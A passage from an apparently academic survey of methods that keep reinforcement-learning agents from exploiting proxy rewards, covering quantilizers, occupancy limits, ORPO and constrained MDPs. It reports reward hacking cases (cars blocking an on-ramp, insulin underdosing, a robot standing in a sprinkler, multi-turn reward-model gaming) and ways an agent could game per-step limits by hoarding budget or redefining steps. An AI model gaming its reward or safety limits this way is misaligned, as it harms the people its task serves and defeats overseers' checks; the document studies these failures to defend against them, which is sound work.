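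The models' forecasts were still useful for deciding when to give up. Stopping a run as soon as the model classified the task as impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

A designer can avoid estimating T by using a schedule whose shares add up to at most B however long the episode lasts. For example, step t can receive B/(t(t + 1)), which gives half the budget to the first step, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third. But late steps get almost nothing. Over the 100 normal rounds, this schedule gains a little over 3, compared with 5.5 for equal shares.

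The other possibility is an odometer. As *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) describes the current distinction, odometers, unlike filters, do not need an upper bound on the loss beforehand. An odometer could track an agent that works indefinitely, but the designer would learn only how far the bound had already weakened. Whitehouse and colleagues add that no odometer is tightest at every length, because one that is tight early on has to be looser later.

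### Saving the budget for one burst

Without a limit per step, an agent may save its whole budget of 2.3 nats for one step, making a single harmful action ten times as likely at a moment it chooses. The bound κ/q already accounts for this, but such a burst leaves a human monitor no time to react and can trigger something irreversible. The fixed maximum in the meter's second rule limits these bursts. If no step may use more than 0.23 nats, an action in any given situation can become at most 1.26 times as likely, and the agent needs at least ten steps to use its whole budget.

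The maximum has no effect in the example with ten important rounds, because each of those rounds would receive 0.23 nats without it. In a task with one decisive choice, it cuts the gain on that choice from 1.75 standard deviations to 0.36. A designer who expects such a choice can leave it to a person or set a larger maximum for it.

### What counts as a step

Under a total budget, the bound stays the same however the designer divides the episode into steps, as long as the meter covers every choice. Under a per-step limit, the bound depends on that division. A fraction of 0.977 at each of 100 actions gives a factor of about 10. If each action consists of 50 tokens and the designer applies the same fraction to every token, the factor is about 10^50. A limit such as "at most 2.3% more likely per step" therefore can't be interpreted until the designer has defined a step.

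The maximum for a single step also depends on how a step is defined. If each typed character counts as a step, an agent that enters a ten-character delete command can use 0.23 nats on each character and put its entire budget into one decision. Allowances that grow with every step, as in *Anchored Decoding*, have a related weakness. An agent could write fifty harmless notes to build up its allowance and then use it all at once, although it could never exceed the total. Counting a step only when the agent changes something outside its own workspace, for example by sending a message or running a command, makes both maneuvers harder.

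## Limiting how often the agent reaches each state

Limiting an episode's likelihood ratio covers even harms that need an exact sequence of steps, but it reduces the agent's performance. Many harms, such as spilled liquids, add up from step to step. For these, the designer can let the agent combine steps in unusual ways, as long as it spends at most 1/q times as much time in each state as the base policy does.

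With q = 0.1, such a limit would have allowed the robot that carried liquids to spend at most one step in a hundred on the wet stretch of floor, instead of nearly the whole episode.

### Why the bound doesn't grow with the horizon

The standard model for such tasks is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the average share of an episode's steps in which policy π is in state s and takes action a. Suppose each step has a hidden cost c(s, a), which is never negative, and the episode's cost is the sum over its T steps. If μ_π(s, a) ≤ μ_b(s, a)/q for every pair of state and action, then

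E_π[C] = T Σ μ_π(s, a)·c(s, a) ≤ (T/q) Σ μ_b(s, a)·c(s, a) = κ/q.

As in the single-choice proof, the designer needs to know κ but not which states are harmful. A longer episode raises κ, because the base policy has more time to cause harm, but the multiplier stays at 1/q. The robot's κ is 0.001, so the limit restores the ceiling of 0.01 that no longer held under step-by-step selection.

The limit should cover pairs of states and actions if the cost depends on what the agent does in a state. Suppose the base policy carries liquids carelessly in a tenth of its wet steps and spills only then, with probability 0.1 per step. A limit on states alone allows the robot one wet step per episode, and if it is always careless there, its expected cost is 0.1, or 100κ. A limit on pairs also restricts careless wet steps to 0.1 per episode, which brings the expected cost back to 0.01.

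Any policy that keeps every trajectory's likelihood ratio at or below 1/q also satisfies the occupancy limit, because the probability of reaching a state is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through it. Some policies satisfy the occupancy limit but not the trajectory limit, and they can gain much more. In the example of 100 independent rounds, if the state records only the current round, the agent can quantilize each round separately and gain ten times as much as it would by selecting whole plans.

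Many training methods discount later steps, giving each step γ times the weight of the one before. This weighting is exact for a task that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, but it undercounts late harm in a task of fixed length. With γ = 0.99, step 1,000 has about 0.00004 of the weight of the first step. If the base policy enters some harmful state at the start of one episode in 100,000, a discounted limit with q = 0.1 lets the agent enter it at step 1,000 of every episode. Designers of long tasks should therefore count all steps equally.

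### A game against an unknown penalty

Kosoy's (2018) AI Alignment Forum post *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find the best policy under this kind of protection when the designer knows the MDP. The approach, called quantilal control, treats the problem as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and then an imaginary opponent assigns each state a penalty P(s) ≥ 0, limited only by the rule that the base policy's average penalty may not exceed 1. The agent's payoff is its average proxy utility minus η times its average penalty. The designer sets η, which plays the role of κ.

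The opponent does best by putting the whole penalty on one state. If the base policy spends a share μ_b(s) of its time in state s, the penalty there can be as high as 1/μ_b(s), and the agent then pays μ_π(s)/μ_b(s) on average. The opponent picks the state where this ratio is largest, so the agent should choose the policy that maximizes

E_π[U] − η × max_s μ_π(s)/μ_b(s).

The maximum is the largest ratio of the agent's occupancy measure to the base policy's. If the agent enters a state that the base policy never visits, the opponent can raise the penalty there without limit, so the best policy avoids such states.

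The best policy doesn't need to depend on the full history. Any policy that does can be replaced by a Markov policy, which uses only the current state and the step number. At each step and in each state, the Markov policy picks actions with the same frequencies as the original, averaged over histories. If the two policies are equally likely to be in each state at one step, they are equally likely to be in each state at the next, so their occupancies and payoffs match. With a constant discount factor, averaging over step numbers too gives a stationary policy, which uses only the current state.

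However, the best policy may have to be random. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state, but under an occupancy limit, a fixed action often leads the agent to spend either too much time in a state or none at all.

### Solving for the occupancies

The policy affects the payoff only through its occupancies, so a program can solve for the occupancies directly. Let φ(s, a) be the discounted share of time spent in state s taking action a. The numbers φ(s, a) describe a possible policy if they are nonnegative, add up to 1, and satisfy a flow equation for every state s′:

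Σ_a φ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)·p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} p(s′ | s, a)·φ(s, a).

Here p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state and p(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to s′. The equation requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the agent arrives there. All these conditions are linear, and so are the objective and the limit. For a fixed q, the problem is a linear program:

- maximize Σ φ(s, a)·U(s), the average proxy utility;
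- subject to the conditions above and to Σ_a φ(s, a) ≤ μ_b(s)/q for every state s.

Kosoy's version replaces the last limit with one extra variable V and, for every state s that the base policy visits, the constraint

V ≤ Σ φ(t, a)·U(t) − η Σ_a φ(s, a)/μ_b(s),

where the first sum runs over all states t and actions a. It also sets φ to zero in states that the base policy never visits, and maximizes V. Either way, the agent's probability of action a in state s is φ(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, and Kosoy proves that this one gives an exact optimal policy when the inputs are rational numbers.

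Suppose a robot has two states, dry floor and wet floor. It starts on dry floor and chooses at each step which floor to be on next. Each step has a 1% chance of being the last, so γ is 0.99. A step on wet floor earns 1 because it is faster, and a step on dry floor earns 0. The base policy moves from dry to wet floor 1% of the time and always moves back on the next step. By the flow equation, its wet occupancy is 0.99 × 0.01 times its dry occupancy. The two occupancies sum to 1, so its wet occupancy is about 0.0098.

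With q = 0.1, the agent may spend up to 0.098 of its time on wet floor. Every wet step earns the same, so the best solution uses all of this and leaves 0.902 for dry floor. The flow equation for the wet state then requires

φ(dry, enter) + φ(wet, stay) = 0.098/0.99 = 0.099.

One solution never stays on the wet floor and steps onto it on 11% of dry steps. Another always stays and steps onto it on only 0.11% of dry steps. No policy that takes a fixed action in each state works, because it either never enters the wet floor or spends about half its time or more there.

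The first solution makes many one-step visits to the wet floor, while the second goes onto it in about one episode in ten and stays there to the end. If harm requires ten wet steps in a row, only the second solution causes it, and the base policy never does. A limit on state-action pairs rules out the second solution because the base policy never stays on wet floor.

The example also shows why a designer might prefer to fix q. In Kosoy's version, no value of η reliably selects an occupancy ratio of 10, because the payoff rises or falls in proportion to the ratio. If η is below 0.0098, the best policy goes straight to the wet floor and stays there, with a ratio of 101. If η is slightly above 0.0098, the agent spends no more time there than the base policy does.

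### What the state has to record

The bound covers hidden costs that add up over states, so the harms it protects against depend on what each state records. The six safety checks, where harm occurs only if the agent skips all of them, are an example.

If the state records only which check comes next, each state-action pair for skipping a check, such as "check 4, skip", has a base probability of 0.1 within its step. With q = 0.1, the agent may skip every check in every episode, just as the step-by-step quantilizer did, and the harm is certain. If the state also records how many checks the agent has skipped, the base policy reaches the final state "six skipped" once in a million episodes, and the agent can reach it at most once in 100,000.

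| What the state records | States with 6 checks | States with 100 checks | Highest chance of harm (6 checks, q = 0.1) | Average checks skipped (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next check | 7 | 101 | certain | 6 |
| The next check and the number skipped | 28 | 5,151 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.2 |
| Every earlier choice | 127 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.2 |

Recording the count gives the same protection and performance as whole-plan selection, but the designer can find the policy with a small linear program and no sampling. This works because the harm depends only on the count. Suppose instead that harm occurs when the agent skips both the second and the fifth check, which the base policy does in 1% of episodes. Many other pairs of skipped checks lead to the same count, and the limit applies only to their combined frequency, so the agent can skip exactly those two in 29% of episodes. That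 is 29 times the base policy's rate, instead of 10 times. To restore the guarantee, the state has to record which checks the agent skipped.

If the state holds the full history, each final state matches exactly one trajectory, and the occupancy limit becomes the whole-trajectory limit. The limit then covers any harm, but the agent gains as little as it would by selecting whole plans. The number of states also grows exponentially with the horizon.

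The designer therefore has to know what a harm could depend on, but not which situations are harmful. For a delivery robot, position, load and speed may be enough. For the trading agent whose million trades encode a computer program, only the full record of trades would be enough.

### A proxy that is reliable only on familiar ground

The linear program requires a complete model of the task. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan developed a version that works by trial and error in large environments. It also differs in its assumption about the proxy reward, which must be r-correlated, meaning that its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

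In their traffic example, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary traffic. But an automated car trained to raise average speed stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Highway traffic then flows freely, while the blocked cars' commutes become endless. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in their driving did not reveal the problem.

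Theorem 5.1 bounds how much the agent can lose. Write U for the proxy, R for the true reward, J for a policy's average reward, and σ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If the agent visits no pair of state and action that the base policy never visits, then

[J_π(R) − J_b(R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J_π(U) − J_b(U)]/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²) },

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. The proof applies the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the chi-squared bound on an episode's cost. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages, and take the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the base policy this difference has variance 1 − r², so changing to the agent's occupancies can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²).

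For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the χ² divergence is 1. The agent is guaranteed to beat the base policy if it raises the proxy by more than 0.6 standard deviations. At that divergence, it can raise the proxy by at most 1 standard deviation, which would guarantee a true gain of 0.5. If r is only 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the largest possible guarantee falls to 0.15.

The theorem allows hidden gains as well as hidden losses, which the quantilizer's bound doesn't, but the designer has to know r. If the reward is a learned model, the designer can estimate r from the model's error on the base policy's behavior, since a mean squared error of at most ε times the true reward's variance implies that r is at least 1 − ε. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r there are tasks where some policy improves on both rewards, yet no policy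 has a bound above zero. An agent that maximizes the bound would then do no better than imitate the base policy.

### Why a small change in actions isn't enough

Language model training usually penalizes differences from the base policy's action probabilities, averaged over steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can give a bound like Theorem 5.1, regardless of its scale or which standard divergence it uses. For any r, there is a task where the penalized objective rises while the true reward falls below the base policy's.

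The construction has four states, two of which only serve to set the correlation. In the third, the true reward is high and the proxy is low, and in the fourth, the true reward is low and the proxy is high. An agent in the third state can stay or move to the fourth, from which it never returns. With γ = 0.99, the base policy moves with probability 1% per step and divides its time equally between the two. An agent that moves with probability 2% differs from the base policy by only 0.004 nats per step, but it spends about twice as long in the fourth state as in the third. As γ approaches 1, the difference in actions shrinks toward zero, but the shift in time spent in each state does not.

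A divergence budget for a whole episode still limits how far the occupancies can move, because it caps the total divergence. The theorem concerns the average divergence per step, and a fixed average lets the total grow with the episode's length.

The same effect appears in a realistic simulator of insulin dosing. The proxy penalizes the cost of insulin, so the trained agent gives slightly less than the base policy at each step. Over time, the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

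### Training with a discriminator

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the agent and the base policy, and record the states and actions each one visits.
2. Train a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two sets of records apart. When training is perfect, its output d(s, a) is the log of the occupancy ratio.
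3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^d − 1 over the agent's records.
4. Subtract a penalty proportional to e^d − 1 from the proxy reward for each pair.
5. Update the agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

They compared occupancy penalties with action penalties in four simulated tasks. Two are the traffic and insulin tasks. A third sets the level of lockdown in a pandemic, with a proxy that ignores political costs. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid and can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where it sees every tomato as watered. The table gives median true reward over five runs, using chi-squared penalties at the best strength for each task.

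| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in every task. In the insulin task, it closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, while the action penalty did slightly worse than no training at all. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty closed only 11% of the gap. Penalizing differences in states alone raised the pandemic score to −10.68. In the tomato task, the agent with the occupancy penalty beat the one trained on the true reward, which shows that training on the true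 reward doesn't always find the best policy.

These figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer can't see. With insulin, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the occupancy penalty's score from −47.5 to −113.3, well below the base policy. Theorem 5.1 implies that a perfectly trained agent couldn't do worse than the base policy at the stronger setting, so the shortfall probably comes from errors in the discriminator or in training.

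### When the estimated occupancies are wrong

Unlike whole-plan selection, an occupancy limit can lose its cost bound if the agent's model of the task is wrong, because the agent may then reach a state far more often than it planned.

Errors in estimating the base policy's occupancies can be just as damaging. Suppose there are 100,000 rare states, each of which the base policy visits once in a million episodes. In a record of 10,000 episodes, about 1,000 of these states appear once by chance, so each seems to occur once in 10,000 episodes, a hundred times the true rate. With q = 0.1, a planner would allow the agent to visit each of them once in 1,000 episodes. If these 1,000 states score well, the agent could visit one of them in nearly every episode, although the base policy does so in only about one episode in a thousand. A cautious designer would treat any state with very few recorded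 visits as unvisited.

ORPO's discriminator avoids counting states, but it has a weakness with rare events. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of its penalty and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². The values are most extreme in rare, unfamiliar states. In the insulin task, the discriminator's output closely matched the correct ratio.

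ORPO worked less well on other tasks. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that its discriminator received too few updates in each round, so the trained agents still visited states that the base policy rarely or never reached. Training the discriminator more greatly reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance. They also proved that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

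The same team replaced ORPO's objective with the exact worst case over every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In standard units, the true reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part that the proxy doesn't capture. If the agent raises the proxy by G, that gain accounts for G² of its divergence, and only the remaining χ² − G² can work against the hidden part. The guaranteed true gain is therefore

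r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 1, the new bound is 0.8, compared with 0.5 from Theorem 5.1. Both bounds cross zero at G = 0.6, so the new one doesn't show that any additional policies are safe, but it gives a better estimate of how much the safe ones gain.

In five environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with ORPO, and similar true rewards. But the evaluation leaves out trajectories that include pairs the base policy never visited, and reports the time spent in those pairs separately. The worst-case scores therefore exclude the region where the theory allows unlimited harm. Liu and colleagues also had to guess r, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

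### When good behavior is as unusual as bad

An occupancy limit can't distinguish a dangerous unfamiliar state from a useful one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, measured how often this matters in four small gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the reward, and one that learned from the true reward, then checked whether any strength of ORPO's penalty would rank the true-reward policy above the other two.

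Often no penalty strength worked. The researchers turned the trained networks into policies in two ways and tested ten runs of each task. With the first method, some penalty strength worked in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three. With the second, the share of successful runs ranged from 0% to 60%. When the best policy departs from the reference about as far as the hack does, a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack also prevents the best policy.

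The test is demanding, since a penalty that doesn't favor the best policy might still lead to a modest, safe improvement on the reference policy. It mostly measures lost capability, and it concerns penalties, which a large enough proxy reward can outweigh. A proxy reward can't outweigh a fixed cap on occupancy, but the cap restricts the useful policy just as it restricts the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a reference policy. Before the agent learns from a new experience, it simulates further training with and without it, and scores both results with its current estimate of reward. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. However, it needs initial data without any reward hacking, and its estimate of reward has to be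 right about what matters. Opryshko and colleagues note that the method wouldn't stop the CoastRunners boat from circling for boosts if the agent had already learned to value boosts.

### Agents that hold long conversations

A language model can still game a reward that covers a whole conversation instead of one reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this by training a model over several turns with a simulated user. The reward model's score kept rising, while the score on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose at first and then fell, as it had in single-turn training. The model exploited some of the same patterns, such as asking several questions at once.

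For a language model that writes text one token at a time, the usual KL penalty, summed over tokens, already limits occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it equals the KL divergence between occupancies, because the state is all the text written so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. They expect the choice between the two penalties to matter once models are trained on multi-turn conversations or with tools. For example, an agent that manages a database can produce the same contents through many different sequences of commands. The designer can then define the state as the database's contents and limit how often the agent reaches each state, instead of limiting the commands it uses to get there.

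Estimating how often an agent reaches each state is hard because there are so many states. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns. Two differently worded requests for the same information also count as separate actions, so evidence about one gives no information about the other. For training, the paper groups actions by meaning. Grouping also makes the estimates needed for an occupancy limit possible, but the choice of groups determines which harms the limit can catch. If a group called "delete old files" includes both a temporary folder and the only copy of a backup, the agent can stay within the limit while deleting the backup every time it would have cleared the folder.

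Limits on changes in the agent's actions also limit changes in its state occupancies, without any need to estimate the occupancies directly. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning teams of language-model agents, includes bounds of this type. If two policies differ by at most ε in total variation at each step, their distributions over states differ by at most tε after t steps. This helps keep training stable, but the bound is too loose to rule out large increases in rare harms. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, it allows a shift of 0.1, so the agent could reach a state in one episode out of ten that the base policy reaches once in a million.

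## Setting a cumulative limit on a named cost

The remedies so far guard against harms that nobody has listed, but they require the agent to stay close to the base policy. Designers can often list some of the harms, though. A delivery company knows that its robots shouldn't damage parcels, and a hospital knows that its software shouldn't send home patients who need a specialist. The designer can then count those events and cap the total.

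The standard model for this is the constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward r(s, a). The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d:

maximize E_π[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E_π[Σ_t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

The designer has written down the cost c and can measure it, unlike the hidden cost C. This approach does not use the base policy, so the agent may do things that no person would ever do, as long as its expected cost stays within the limit.

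### A price on damaged parcels

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries a day. Going by road earns 1 per delivery and never damages anything. A shortcut earns 3 but damages the parcel with probability 0.1. The designer allows two damaged parcels a day on average. The best policy within this limit takes the shortcut on 20 deliveries and earns 140 a day. Never taking the shortcut would earn 100, and always taking it would earn 300 but damage ten parcels a day on average.

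In larger tasks with known states and transitions, a designer can use the linear program over occupancies from the previous section. The designer keeps the flow equations and replaces the separate limit on every state with a single constraint, Σ φ(s, a)·c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d.

If every delivery looks the same to the robot, the best policy has to take the shortcut at random, with probability 0.2, because a fixed action would damage either no parcels or ten. With a single cost limit, though, some best policy randomizes in at most one state. A linear program always has a best solution with no more positive variables than rows, and this program has one row per state plus one for the cost. Each visited state needs at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have a second.

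The solution also gives a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is the extra reward that one more unit of permitted cost would allow. Permitting one more damaged parcel would allow ten more shortcuts, each worth 2 more than the road, so here λ is 20. If the designer subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. When λ is 20, the shortcut earns 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1, the same as the road. At 19 the robot would always take the shortcut, and at 21 it never would.

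Training programs usually learn the price. After each round they apply the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d)),

so the price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes, this approach reaches the best policy in the limit of infinite data. The route there can be rough. With α = 0.1 and a starting price of zero, the robot takes every shortcut for the first 25 days and damages about 250 parcels, when the limit allows 50. After that it settles into a cycle of one day of shortcuts followed by four days on the road. The average over the cycle is exactly two damaged parcels a day, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that either always takes the shortcut or never does.

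### The six checks, with the harm named and unnamed

In the example of the six safety checks, suppose the designer names skipping all six as the harm and limits it to one episode in 100,000. The state has to record how many checks the agent has skipped. The best policy then skips five checks in every episode and the sixth in one episode in 100,000. The whole-plan quantilizer with the same limit skips only 2.2 checks on average.

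If nobody names the harm and the designer limits only something else, such as the money the agent spends, the agent skips all six checks every time. A partial list of harms can fail just as badly, for example if harm also occurs whenever the agent skips both the second and fifth checks and the list omits this.

| Policy | Checks skipped | Skips all six | Skips both the second and the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
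| Base policy | 0.6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Whole-plan 0.1-quantilizer | 2.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Limit on skipping all six | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | up to 100% |
| Limits on both harms | 5 | at most 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The agent with one limit does only one check, and unless that is the second or the fifth, it causes the unlisted harm in every episode. Adding that harm to the list fixes this with almost no loss in performance, because the agent only has to keep one of those two checks.

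The main argument for constraints is that they leave the agent far more capable than a divergence budget does, provided the list of costs is complete. They are also easier to audit, since an inspector can compare a log of damaged parcels with the limit but cannot easily check a likelihood ratio, and they suit tasks that have no trusted base policy.

Limits are also easier to set than penalties. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle. With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot did not keep to the safe area, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

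*Correlated Proxies* argues that constraints merely move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. This seems right for open-ended work, since a designer who could list every way an agent with internet access could do harm could probably have written a good reward too. The objection is weaker where the serious harms are few and leave a clear record, as with parcels or payments.

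A harm can also be known but hard to count as it builds up. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulated a bricklayer's working life, which ended early if the agent spent too little time on its main activity over five years. The agent saw no running cost and learned of the limit only by crossing it. Its careers ended at an average age of 27.8, though they could have lasted to 65. When training continued after the agent crossed the limit, with a fixed penalty for each year below the threshold, careers ended even earlier, at 24.7. When the researchers fixed the division of time in advance so that the agent couldn't break the rule, careers lasted to 65 in all ten training runs.

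### Limits on the average and limits on every run

The limit d applies to an average, so rare overruns can be very large. An agent limited to an average of $100 per episode can spend nothing in 999 episodes and $100,000 in the next.

For example, if the delivery robot takes each shortcut with probability 0.2, it damages more than two parcels on 32% of days. Another policy takes every shortcut on one day in five, damaging about ten parcels, and takes none on the other days. Both policies earn 140 and damage two parcels a day on average, so the constrained MDP ranks them equally.

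Training sometimes averages costs across different prompts, so a language model can meet its limit while still giving dangerous answers to some of them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this problem as "safety compensation," in which the negative costs of safe answers offset the positive costs of unsafe ones.

To limit the cost of every run, the designer can include the remaining budget in the state, as with the running meter for divergence. Each step subtracts its cost, and the agent may take only actions whose cost cannot exceed what is left. The robot then takes shortcuts until it has damaged two parcels and uses the road for the rest of the day. On average it still takes about 20 shortcuts and earns about 140, but it never damages a third parcel.

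The guarantee requires a known maximum cost for each action and an action that adds no cost and is always available. A surgeon halfway through an operation has no such action. Including the budget in the state also multiplies the number of states, so a task with 10,000 states and 100 budget levels becomes one with a million. Neural networks can avoid listing the states. *SeqRoute* (2026), a method for choosing between a cheap and an expensive language model during a conversation, gives its network the remaining budget as one more input and ends the session when the budget runs out. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one and avoids learned prices, which the paper describes as unstable.

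### Limits on the tail

A limit on every run may be too strict if some overruns are unavoidable. A chance constraint instead limits their probability:

P(total cost > ℓ) ≤ ε.

A chance constraint ignores how large the overruns are. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for their size by requiring the average cost of the costliest fraction ε of runs to stay at or below ℓ. Any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint.

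Both are hard to train with because they depend on rare runs. With ε = 0.02, a batch of 100 runs contains about two that matter. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality guarantees the chance constraint if μ is below ℓ and

(1/ε − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

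For ε = 0.02, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. This rule is very cautious. For the robot that takes each shortcut with probability 0.2, the smallest limit that passes is 11.8 damaged parcels, and the robot exceeds that limit on fewer than one day in a million. Assuming instead that costs follow a normal distribution can badly understate the risk, by a factor of two million in one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks.

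They tested the methods on three simulated tasks with 30 training runs each and ε = 0.02. The table shows the share of runs that met the limit over the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

| Method | Robot with limited battery | Reaching a goal among hazards | Crossing an icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0%, 1,321 | 0%, 69.0 | 0%, 1.00 |
| Chance constraint, counted directly | 0%, 203 | 0%, 12.1 | 7%, 0.96 |
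| CVaR limit | 0%, 123 | 87%, 6.4 | 53%, 0.93 |
| Cantelli limit | 100%, 81 | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 0.67 |

The Cantelli limit was the most reliable of these four methods, apart from one tie, but it earned the least in every task. In the battery task it earned 6% of what the unlimited agent did. Some of that loss comes from having a limit at all, and some comes from the inequality being conservative.

A limit can also be so strict that no policy meets it. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes heating controllers that had to keep a building within comfort bounds at all times. Some episodes began with the building outside those bounds, so every policy had a positive expected violation. The learned penalty weight rose to its maximum of 100 in all ten runs, fifty times the largest fixed weight in the comparison. A small positive limit would have let the learned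 weight settle, but it would have limited the total violation instead of requiring comfort at every step.

Designers therefore need to decide in advance what training should do when no policy qualifies. In that case, Tangri and Calliess's program stops pursuing reward and lowers the average cost first, then the tail cost.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and the horizon

A policy trained with a learned penalty weight can exceed its cost limit while the weight is still adjusting. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the first general-purpose method meant to keep neural-network policies close to their limits throughout training. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward whose estimated cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the previous policy is at most δ. If no such policy exists, CPO takes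 a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

The estimates assume that the new policy visits the same states as the old one, which is only roughly true. Proposition 2 of the paper bounds the resulting error:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)².

J_C is the expected discounted cost, and ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost that letting the new policy choose the next action can cause in any state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how long a change in behavior can keep shifting which states the agent reaches, and the other reflects how long the costs of those states add up.

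| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Possible excess over d with δ = 0.01 | Largest δ that keeps the excess to ε_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 13 ε_C | 6 × 10^(−5) |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1,400 ε_C | 5 × 10^(−9) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 141,000 ε_C | 5 × 10^(−13) |

To keep the same worst case, a horizon ten times as long needs a δ about 10,000 times smaller, and training slows accordingly. δ may need to be even smaller, because ε_C can also grow with the horizon. Achiam and colleagues recognized that updates small enough for the theory would be too small to use, so the practical algorithm takes larger steps and checks the estimated cost after each one. The bound also doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

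In tests on simulated robots, CPO held the cost close to its limit. The learned-penalty method usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it along the way. In one task, the cost spiked when the robot learned to run, because the penalty weight could not rise fast enough. Starting with a high penalty weight of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could reduce the reward substantially.

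CPO's KL limit is not a divergence budget, because it measures the distance from the previous update and not from a trusted policy.

Learning without any violations seems to require something like a base policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) proves that an agent can, with high probability, stay within its limit in every training episode if the designer supplies a policy already known to be safe and a bound on that policy's cost that lies below the limit.

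### What constrained training achieved in language models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, brought limits on a named cost to language models. People compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns a cost from the harmfulness comparisons. Training then maximizes the reward while adjusting a penalty on the cost to keep its average below a threshold. The cost model is itself a proxy, so the limit covers only the harms that model detects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method also gives no formal assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes training that meets it with high probability. Individual answers can still be harmful when the average is within the limit.

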